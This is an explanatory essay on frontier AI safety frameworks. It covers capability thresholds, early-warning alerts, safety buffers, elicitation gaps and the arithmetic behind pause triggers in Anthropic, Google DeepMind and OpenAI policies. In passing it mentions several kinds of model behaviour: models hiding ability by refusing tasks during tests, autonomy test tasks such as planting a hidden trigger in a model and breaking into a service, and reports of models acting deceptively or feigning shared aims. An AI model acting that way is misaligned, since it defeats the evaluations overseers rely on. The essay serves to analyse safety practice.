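# Safety buffers and early-warning evaluations: why AI developers set thresholds below the dangerous level

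## What the frameworks are and where the margin sits

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out which abilities in its models would call for stronger safeguards, and how it will test for them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The frameworks cover abilities that could contribute to harm on a very large scale, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or to automate AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such document in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve developers had one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

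Many of these developers also promise to act before a model becomes dangerous. They run tests that should give a positive result early, and they leave a margin between that result and the level at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. People disagree about whether this margin exists in practice and whether the level above it is closely related to real danger.

Most large developers have a framework because they promised to write one. In May 2024, at an AI summit hosted by the UK and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported at the time that the signatories had promised to publish how they would measure their models' risks and when a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks by then, and Google DeepMind had published its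 own four days earlier. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, lists six signatories that had still published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and two more (IBM and Samsung) that had published something of a different kind. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

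### The if-then rule

The core rule of a framework is that if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place. X is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve documents.

The safeguards a framework requires usually have two parts. One is security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's filters. The other is a set of controls on how people use the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, sets out safeguards for a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. These safeguards include automatic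 filters on requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the filters, and precautions against theft.

A rule of this form requires a developer to stop if its model reaches X before Y is ready. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve documents and conditions for halting development in eight. These counts don't measure how firmly each developer has committed itself. Anthropic, for instance, now separates what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

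Developers write the rule as a conditional, rather than applying the strongest safeguards from the start, largely because safeguards have drawbacks. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, warned that safeguards can slow innovation and reduce access to useful abilities, so Google DeepMind matches their strength to the threshold. This approach works only if the developer notices in time that the condition has been met.

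### Three naming schemes

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered packages of safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for the ASL-3 package when a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Anthropic still uses the levels to describe its current protections, but for more capable future models it asks for a strong argument that the risk is low instead of a fixed list of controls.

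Unlike Anthropic's levels, which describe safeguards, Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels describe a model's abilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. The first CBRN level, for example, covers a model that gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".

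OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. In biology, a model reaches High if a novice could create a known threat with its help. It reaches Critical if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if the model, connected to laboratory equipment, could carry out the whole production cycle without a human.

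All of these are capability thresholds. They do not line up neatly across companies, though, partly because the companies measure from different starting points.

### Uplift and elicitation

Most thresholds for misuse concern uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than without it. A model that recites a textbook gives little uplift to somebody who owns the textbook, so the size of the uplift depends on what else the person without the model can use. Google's baseline contains no generative AI, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Google raises security to level 2+*. The baseline for OpenAI's biological threshold is the tools available in 2021. For Anthropic's novel weapons threshold, it is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

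These baselines stay fixed while public tools improve, so a new model can cross a threshold even if it adds nothing to what a rival's model already offers. Google accounts for this later, when it considers what other public models can do in deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the threshold itself compares a model with a past baseline, crossing it does not always mean that the new model has made the world more dangerous.

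The second difficulty is that developers cannot observe a model's full ability directly. They have to draw it out, which is called elicitation. Methods include giving better instructions, letting the model reason step by step, providing software tools, allowing more computing time per answer, training the model further on the task, and drawing many answers and keeping the best. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy's online history that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques of this sort, though the company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

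The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do with better elicitation. It matters because the people a developer worries about may try harder than the developer's testers. Google accepts this for misuse and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it does not expect any outside group to put in significantly more effort than it does, and where it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own work.

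### Two gaps on one scale

Imagine a single scale of rising ability in one domain, say biological weapons. Three points on it matter.

The lowest of the three levels is the alert threshold, which is the result on early-warning evaluations, or other evidence, that requires the developer to look closer or act. An early-warning evaluation is a test meant to give a positive result before a model reaches a capability threshold. The capability threshold is the next level up, and the highest is the level at which severe harm becomes likely without safeguards. The safety buffer is the deliberate distance from the alert threshold to the capability threshold, and the threshold-to-harm margin is the distance from the capability threshold to the level of likely severe harm.

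Google gives the clearest account of the safety buffer. Its alert thresholds are meant to flag that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level before the next full assessment, so the buffer must be at least as wide as the progress possible between two assessments. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. A buffer that is too narrow results in overshoot, where the model passes the capability threshold before the developer has noticed or prepared. An alert does not by itself mean that a model is dangerous, so when a model triggers one, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually centres on safeguards, but if the risk is acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, Google may reset the alert instead.

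Ability has no natural unit for measuring the width of a buffer. One solution is to use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better methods, or roughly the computation needed to reach the same model without them. In Anthropic's example, a developer that trains with three times the computation and methods three times as efficient increases its effective compute 3 × 3 = 9 times. A buffer in this unit is a claim about how much more effective compute the next training run could use before the model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's first policy set its buffer at six times, a figure the company later dropped.

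Google's newer Tracked Capability Levels, which also sit below the critical ones, mark the points at which a model might contribute to harm that is significant but less than severe. They are distinct from alert thresholds, and each has its own proportionate safeguards.

The threshold-to-harm margin is harder to estimate, and none of the definitions above gives its size. Google's wording suggests that the threshold is below the level at which harm becomes likely, because it describes a minimal set of capabilities that is necessary for harm. An attack also requires a person willing to carry it out, materials, and many things to go right, so the margin may be large. Its size also depends on the harm in question. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and its threshold for novel weapons refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19. The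 same threshold could be slightly below the level at which a small attack becomes likely and far below the level for a pandemic.

The two gaps can come apart completely. Take an invented model called Kestrel, and pretend that its ability to help a would-be attacker has a score from 0 to 100, with severe harm likely from 90 upwards. That last number is a fact about the world, which no framework can change. Two developers could still place their thresholds like this:

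| | Alert threshold | Capability threshold | Severe harm likely | Safety buffer | Threshold-to-harm margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework A | 50 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Framework B | 50 | 50 | 90 | 0 | 40 |

Both frameworks have their first alarm at 50, which is 40 points below the level of severe harm. Suppose Kestrel improves from 45 to 60 between two rounds of tests. Under A, the developer has an early warning and time to build safeguards. Under B, the developer has passed its official threshold without safeguards ready, which looks like a serious failure even though Kestrel is still 30 points short of severe harm.

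Suppose that a later Kestrel scores 80 in the developer's tests, but outsiders with better elicitation can get it to score 92. Under B this does little harm, because the safeguards should have been in place since the score reached 50. Under A the developer has followed its rule and still has a dangerous model without mandatory safeguards. A wide safety buffer helps only if the developer uses the warning. Bad measurement is less dangerous with a wide threshold-to-harm margin, but the developer then has to put safeguards on models that may not need them.

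Developers rarely have a clear score, so they often try to rule a threshold out by showing that a model is clearly below it. Some frameworks treat the threshold as reached if they cannot. A model can then officially cross the threshold at a lower level of capability, and how much lower depends on how good the tests are. This has already happened. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model. In February 2026, Anthropic did rule out its automated AI research threshold for Claude Opus 4.6, but added that doing so with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A public statement that a model has "reached" a threshold may therefore mean only that the developer could not show it was below the threshold.

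### Two opposite complaints

One complaint about the frameworks is that their thresholds trigger too early to indicate danger. A model passes a test that experts wrote and the developer declares a higher level of risk, but little harm follows, because the tests measure knowledge and real attacks fail for other reasons. Anthropic conceded part of this in 2024, when it gave up fixed tests. It explained that such tests could miss new risks and could also be "overly conservative relative to the actual threshold of concern". In the same revision, it changed a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a checkpoint for further study, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it had first set, did not warrant ASL-3.

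The opposite complaint is that the thresholds are too high to matter, because people can do serious damage with weaker models for a while before any model reaches a threshold, and no rule requires anyone to prevent it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 edition, expresses moderate worry about OpenAI's thresholds, most of all the one for cyber. A related objection is that the 2025 edition removed the Low and Medium levels that sat below High on OpenAI's earlier scale. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, another commentary, grants that these levels triggered little, but defends them as a way to see how far up the scale a model had moved.

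The complaints contradict each other only when they concern the same threshold. Framework A would attract both, the first against its alert at 50 and the second against its capability threshold at 90. The first complaint becomes stronger if people who use an above-threshold model do no better at the steps of a real attack than people without it. The second becomes stronger if a model that its developer had placed below the threshold is involved in severe harm or a near miss.

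## The reasoning for a margin, with the arithmetic

A developer that has promised safeguards by the time a model reaches some level of ability can't wait for a test to show that the model has reached it, because by then the developer has probably already broken the promise. This is the simplest argument for a safety buffer, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can accept it. Deciding how wide the buffer should be is harder, because that depends on what can happen between one clean test and the day the safeguards work.

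### Why the alarm has to come early

Developers test models at intervals. Anthropic explained in its first policy, from 2023, that developers train models in discrete sizes, that testing a model partway through training takes effort, and that serious tests are slow, partly because testers may need to train the model further before running them. Because the model keeps improving between tests, it can overshoot the threshold before the next one if there is no buffer.

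Tests also miss some of what a model can do, and the buffer has to cover this elicitation gap. One cause Anthropic lists is that a model may refuse a dangerous task it could do. A test score is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to an estimate of it.

People keep finding better ways to use a model after testing ends, and some of these cost very little. Anthropic's threshold allowed for some of this by counting a model as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous ability or could gain it through further work costing less than 1% of the original training. But testers can apply only the techniques they know about, so the buffer also has to cover those invented later.

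Safeguards also take time to build. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR in 2023 on the first proposals for such policies, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that nobody had a dependable defence against jailbreaks (patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its own rules) or knew when one would arrive. Developers also needed strong security for the model's weights. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) adds that a risk with a quick and cheap remedy does not need a threshold, because the developer can apply the remedy as soon as the risk looks plausible. Developers need early warning for measures that take a long time to prepare or that nobody has invented yet.

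A developer can recover from all of these errors while the model runs only on its own servers, because it can add filters or withdraw the model. The developer can no longer do either once somebody steals the weights or it publishes them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends a wider margin for models whose developers intend to publish the weights, such as a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert.

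### Anthropic's four and six

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to test a model after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design the tests to trigger while the model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the level of concern. It made this sixfold buffer larger than the fourfold test interval so that training could continue safely while the tests ran.

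If a model reaches the level of concern at 600 units, the alarm is at 100. In the worst case, the developer tests at 99 and finds nothing. The next test is due after a fourfold rise, at 396, and sets off the alarm. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 between 396 and 600 to cover everything else that can go wrong.

The general condition is a product, because each step multiplies effective compute:

interval × growth during testing and response × later improvement ≤ buffer

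Growth during testing and response is the rise in effective compute from the start of the test until the developer either stops training or has its safeguards working. Later improvement is any further capability people get out of the model afterwards, including ability the test missed. With Anthropic's numbers, 4 × growth × improvement must be at most 6, so growth × improvement can be at most 1.5. If effective compute grows 1.2 times while the tests run, later improvement can add only another factor of 1.25. Testing at every doubling of effective compute, which Anthropic mentioned as a possibility for higher safety levels, would raise the limit on growth × improvement from 1.5 to 3.

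These factors are easier to judge as lengths of time. If a developer's effective compute grows steadily at tenfold a year, it takes 12 × log₁₀(factor) months to grow by a given factor. This rate is only an assumption, so the table also shows a slower one.

| | At 10x a year | At 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole buffer (6x) | 9.3 months | 15.5 months |
| Test interval (4x) | 7.2 months | 12 months |
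| What is left (1.5x) | 2.1 months | 3.5 months |

Nine months may sound comfortable, but in the unlucky case the developer has about two.

The three-month rule helps when growth is steady. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises by a factor of only about 1.8 in three months, so the three-month test comes well before the fourfold one. That leaves a factor of 3.4, or 6.3 months, before the level of concern. But growth is not steady during a large training run. A 90-day run on a fixed set of chips that would end exactly at the level of concern passes the alarm level on day 15. If a test takes place just before then, the fourfold rule doesn't trigger another until day 60, with only 30 days left, and the three-month test may come too late to matter.

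Neither 30 days nor two months is long enough to build strong security from nothing, so the design depends on the developer pausing when the alarm goes off and staying paused until the safeguards are ready. If the developer keeps scaling at tenfold a year and needs six months to build them, that adds a factor of 3.2. The total is then 4 × 3.2, or about 13, which is more than twice the buffer.

Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready, and then to work out how close the model was to the next level. If the test had been too cautious and the true buffer was wider than sixfold, the company could write new tests, revise the policy and continue. If the model was close to the next level, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined the level after that and put the required security in place. If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the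 weights at once and its leaders would decide whether to delete them. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for emergencies, but it expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

This last expectation is weaker for stolen or published weights. A developer that still controls its model can test again each quarter and respond, so the buffer has to cover only a few months of later improvement. Once the weights are stolen or published, it has to cover all later improvement. If new techniques added a factor of 1.2 each quarter, the spare factor of 1.5 would cover two quarters (1.44) but not three (1.73).

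The figure of six, which Anthropic said it had "aimed" for, has a more basic weakness. To place an alarm six times below a level, a developer has to know how much effective compute it takes to reach that level, and nobody can observe this before a model gets there. Anthropic suggested measuring effective compute by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This tends to improve smoothly with more training, but a dangerous ability may not.

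### One success in ten tries

For autonomy, Anthropic used a second kind of buffer that did not depend on compute. The danger was a model that could gather resources and survive on its own while people tried to shut it down. Anthropic tested for simpler steps towards this, each of which would take a competent human expert about two to eight hours. The five provisional tasks included retraining a public language model to have a hidden trigger and breaking into a deliberately weak copy of Anthropic's own service.

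A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the alarm went off if the model passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic accepted a single success because it reasoned that a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved without much difficulty until it succeeds most of the time. The company also allowed roughly $1,000 of computation for each attempt, about what it would pay an expert for eight hours, and wanted a person to read the records of failed attempts in case poor elicitation had caused the failure.

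The rule is more sensitive than it looks, because a model passes a task if it succeeds in just one of ten tries. If it succeeds on a fraction *s* of its tries, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰, which is 65% for a success rate of 10% and 40% for a success rate of 5%. The alarm goes off when the model passes at least three of the five tasks. Assuming that the tries are independent and the tasks equally hard, a model with a 10% success rate sets off the alarm about 77% of the time, and one with a 5% success rate about 32% of the time. A rule that required success in most of the tries would almost never catch either model.

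It is unclear how this compares with a factor of six, because success rates and effective compute are different units, and we can't tell from Anthropic's description of the 50% mark as "conservative" how far below the danger it is. The policy also used the 50% score to define the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy, so for this ability the alarm and the capability threshold were the same point. Any margin was above the threshold, between a model that passes tests in a laboratory and one that can survive in the world. Anthropic thought this margin was real because it judged that a model at ASL-3 would be unlikely to persist outside the laboratory.

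### How sure is sure enough

In practice, a test gives the developer a probability *q* that the model is dangerous, rather than the yes or no assumed so far, and the developer has to decide whether *q* is high enough to act on. Decision theory has a standard rule for this. Let *F* be the loss from a false alarm, meaning the money, delay and lost benefits when a developer restricts a harmless model. Let *M* be the loss from a miss, meaning the harm when a developer fails to restrict a dangerous one.

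The expected cost of acting is (1 − *q*) × *F*, and the expected cost of waiting is *q* × *M*. Acting is better when the second is larger, which happens when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when the probability that the model is dangerous reaches 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act at 1%. A developer can therefore be right to add safeguards even when it thinks a model is very probably harmless.

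This also explains why some frameworks treat a threshold as reached when the developer cannot rule it out. With a trigger at 1%, the developer needs to be 99% sure that the model is below the threshold before it can leave the safeguards off. Raman and colleagues describe a similar choice for trials that measure uplift. A developer can compare the threshold with either the average uplift or the top of the confidence interval, which is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose the threshold is 15 percentage points and a trial finds an uplift of 10, with an interval from 2 to 18. The model passes by the first rule and fails by the second. When the interval overlaps the threshold like this, Raman and colleagues recommend more work with a larger sample. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the width of the interval, to between 6 and 14 if the average stayed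 the same, and the model would then pass by both rules. Better measurement therefore lets a developer use a narrower buffer, up to a point.

The formula assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If the safeguards stop only half of it, the trigger in the 99-to-1 case rises from 1% to about 2%, because acting achieves less.

A bigger problem is that a company bears most of the loss from a false alarm on its own model, while other people bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. If the company bears all of *F* but only a tenth of *M*, its own best trigger in the same case is about 9% instead of 1%. It could follow the formula honestly and still wait far too long from everyone else's point of view. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to have a say in where the trigger is set.

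### Where the capability threshold should go

The formula needs a definition of "dangerous", and a buffer is only as good as the threshold it protects. One way to choose that threshold is to start from harm and work backwards. In aviation, for example, US rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes similar limits for AI, called risk thresholds, which state how likely a harm of a given severity may be.

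Under this method, a developer first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the paths that lead from a model's abilities to harm, including the other things that have to happen along the way. Finally, it finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable limit and sets the capability threshold there.

This example of the method uses invented numbers. Suppose that society will accept at most one chance in 1,000 per year that a model leads to a certain kind of attack, and that one group a year seriously attempts one. Police, a lack of materials or bad luck stop 95% of the groups that have the knowledge they need. The model may then raise the group's chance of getting that knowledge by at most 2 percentage points, since 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. If those obstacles instead stop 99.5% of such groups, the model may raise the chance by 20 points, so a different guess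 about the obstacles changes the capability threshold by a factor of ten.

The guess matters because there is little data to improve it. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and want risk thresholds to inform but not determine the choice of capability thresholds until the estimates become more reliable. They also think developers have tended to ask only whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that is, which can make the thresholds too strict.

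Raman and colleagues, by contrast, want thresholds that are "good, not perfect", and would rather err towards safety while evidence is scarce. They would generally set the limit at a "substantial" increase in risk, which they define as more than a detectable one, to leave some distance before a "severe" increase. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because at the time of their report, in early 2025, people could get round virtually all of them.

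The disagreement is about how much a developer should rely on obstacles it doesn't control. Koessler and colleagues are right that these obstacles exist, and a threshold that ignores them will often be well below the point of likely harm. Such a threshold may be reasonable when nobody knows how strong the obstacles are, but it becomes a mistake if people forget that it is already cautious and add more caution at each later stage. A developer that builds in a factor of three in its picture of the attacker, again in its threshold, and again in its test will sound the alarm too early by a factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), without anyone having chosen a margin that large.

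Karnofsky calls a capability threshold a tripwire, and thinks one is worthwhile only if the safeguards would reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful applications. Because that is a high bar, he looks for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial" likelihood of more than $10 billion. The harm must also be hard to stop once it starts. AI-assisted fraud may fail this test, because banks would improve their defences after early cases, before the losses became enormous.

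Six abilities make his provisional list:

- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a moderately resourced state to build far more damaging weapons of this kind
- bringing such a state's cyber operations up to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of serious software flaws
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for a given effect
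- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it

For the first of these, the Carnegie Endowment paper makes the tripwire unusually concrete. The would-be attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The model crosses the tripwire if it gives this person more than about a 10% chance of success. Karnofsky considers the case for the two cyber tripwires weaker than for some of the others, and says that none of the work on estimating the threats had yet led to an in-depth public report. His damage test has dollar figures for severity but only adjectives for likelihood, so two people could apply it to the same threat and disagree. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, through whom he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is a reason to want the missing threat estimates from somebody else, though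 it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### The price of false alarms

An early trigger will produce false alarms, partly because most tests are deliberately easier than the task people worry about. If a model can't answer questions about biology, it probably can't coach somebody through making a weapon. Failing an easy test is therefore good evidence of safety, but passing it is only weak evidence of danger. As models improve, they pass the easy tests first, so the alarms begin while the danger may still be a long way off.

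False alarms cost money and deprive people of useful things, such as help with medical research that relies on the same biology that worries the developer. False alarms also affect how people treat the next alarm. If a developer acts at a probability of 1% and its estimates are good, 99 out of every 100 alarms at that level will be false. Each was worth acting on, but a company is unlikely to stay alert through fifty of them. The formula assumes that people respond to every alarm in the same way, and if they stop responding, a low trigger gives no protection.

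There is already some indirect evidence of this. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that a careful person might have written in 2020, such as a model behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. The post claims that models have since met or nearly met all of these conditions, and concludes that developers should pause now. Nobody broke a promise, because nobody had signed such a list, but the example shows that an event that would have looked alarming in advance can seem ordinary once it happens. A sceptic could reply that people learned more in the meantime and were right to relax. Both explanations fit the facts, which is a good reason to write down in advance what should happen after an alarm.

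The best reply to the objection about false alarms is that an alarm need not lead straight to the most expensive response. In the formula, *F* depends on what the developer does. Suppose that a miss would cost 9,900 units:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Act when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Closer testing | 1 | about 0.01% |
| Stronger safeguards | 100 | 1% |
| A long pause | 1,100 | 10% |

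The costs are invented, and the first row overstates the benefit of closer testing, which prevents harm only if the developer acts on the results. Still, the pattern is sound. A very early trigger is justified when the response is easy to carry out, and a developer can save more burdensome responses for stronger evidence. For example, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed tests to begin with a simple multiple-choice quiz and continue to a thorough evaluation only if the model did well.

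Older industries use a similar scheme with two limits, which Koessler and colleagues describe. It began in British health and safety law and is now common in nuclear power and shipping. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Below the lower limit, the operator doesn't have to do anything more. In between, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Critics say the scheme is vague and encourages too much caution. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could also require a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to bring in outside testers. These steps disrupt a company much less than a pause would, and they make it harder to quietly ignore an alarm.

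A weakness of graded responses is that the mildest one is usually another test, and a company with a product to sell can always find a reason to run one more. Anthropic's 2023 procedure had a similar weakness, because the company itself decided whether an alarm had been too cautious and could then replace the test. Sometimes that would be the right decision, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was correcting a real error or doing what suited it.

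Karnofsky proposes deciding in advance where testing ends by giving each tripwire a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless laboratory task that is as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes could still lack the dangerous ability, because success in a controlled setting does not guarantee success outside it. But no harder test would be left to show that the model was safe, so he argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and put the safeguards in place.

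## What the published frameworks and rules promise

Of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, only Anthropic has ever published a size for its safety buffer, and it withdrew the figure after 13 months. All three companies still promise some form of early warning. Their promises differ in how much an outsider could check and how easily the company can change them.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic's first policy had a strict rule for false alarms. After pausing to investigate, staff could replace a test that had been too cautious, but Anthropic (2023) required them to amend the policy before training could continue. The board of directors had to approve every amendment after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body with a say in how Anthropic is run, and the amendment had to appear in the policy before it took effect. Resuming training after a false alarm therefore required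 a board decision and a public record, even if everyone inside the company agreed that the alarm was false.

To prepare for a pause, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one, and to forecast before each training run how likely the model was to reach the next level. It didn't treat these forecasts as commitments. As another kind of buffer, it would define the tests for ASL-4 before training any model past the ASL-3 warning threshold.

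Anthropic could loosen its own rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify. When Anthropic compared its models with the existing level of risk, it excluded other companies' language models, because counting them could start a "race to the bottom".

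In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of how well it had kept these promises. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. This delay matters very little, because three days add about 2% to effective compute at the tenfold yearly growth assumed earlier. More seriously, in one domain, which Anthropic did not name, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence, so staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal because abilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but the actual size of the buffer in that domain was unknown.

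### Proving that a model is far enough away

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 15 October 2024 and removed the tests from the policy. Anthropic's best tests changed so often that the company thought it impractical for the board to approve each one in advance. The complaint was fair, but the change also meant that staff no longer needed the board's approval to replace a test that had just produced a warning.

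Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last edition to use this design. Anthropic first ran a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model qualified after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Otherwise, Anthropic did not have to test further, although its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could still order a full assessment.

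Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because it found that the shorter one pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The longer interval uses up more of the safety buffer. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises by a factor of about 3.2 in six months, and by about 3.8 if the full assessment takes another month, which was the company's target. A sixfold buffer would then leave a factor of 1.6 for later improvement, compared with 2.8 if the tests were three months apart and the assessment still took a month.

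By then, however, Anthropic had dropped the sixfold buffer. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how wide the buffer should be, though it still aimed to set a precise one. Staff now had to forecast informally how much additional training and better elicitation would improve the results before the next round of evaluations. Withdrawing a number the company couldn't measure was honest, but it means outsiders can't repeat the last paragraph's calculation for the actual policy.

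The replacement was a change in the burden of proof. In the full assessment, staff had to make the case that the model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold unless widely accessible techniques improved surprisingly fast. They had to:

- map the most likely and most damaging threats
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from a version without safety training
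- forecast how the results would change by the next round

The case had to include some headroom for changes that a thief or customer might make to the model in the months after testing. This headroom served the same purpose as the old buffer, and Anthropic admitted that it was very difficult to estimate.

If staff could not make this case, the company had to act as though the model had passed the threshold, add the ASL-3 safeguards, and check that the model did not need ASL-4. The invented model Kestrel, for example, has a true score of 55 and a capability threshold of 90. Good tests might show that its score is below 65, so the company could keep the existing safeguards. But if poor tests showed only that the score was below 95, the company would have to strengthen the safeguards even though Kestrel was 35 points short of the threshold. Anthropic warned that it might be unable for a long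 period to rule out that a model had passed a threshold, even though the model was not demonstrably close to it.

This design is better than a fixed buffer in one respect, because the margin widens automatically when the testers know less. It works only if they know how poor their tests are, since a team that wrongly believes it has shown a score below 65 gets no protection from the rule. Anthropic also did not define how far below a threshold was far enough. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that, and they had to send their decision to the board and the Trust before releasing the model, but they did not need either body's approval.

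Anthropic kept the older kind of early-warning test for AI research, where it had two capability thresholds. The lower was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher was the ability to cause a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic said it could rule out both by testing for something easier, the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Once a model could do these, the company would start testing for the thresholds themselves, and it aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place by then. The gap between an eight-hour software task and a full job is a buffer, although nobody has quantified it.

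The duty to pause became narrower. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the two executives could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or sending questions on a risky subject to a weaker model. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. Until ASL-3 security was ready, it also had to pause the training of any new model that became as capable as that one. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps only rarely.

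Some later edits weakened the promises without moving any threshold. In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities do not naturally arrive in groups. In version 2.2, from May 2025, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. It gave a plausible reason: the biological threat it had in mind required many people to reach an unguarded model, and a jailbreak was more likely than theft to make that possible.

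A footnote in the 2.x policies also reversed Anthropic's 2023 position on competition. It said Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation.

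### Promises that depend on competitors

This footnote became the central idea of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version introduced an appendix of commitments related to competitors, regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, the earlier editions had committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Four revisions followed within five months, ending with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

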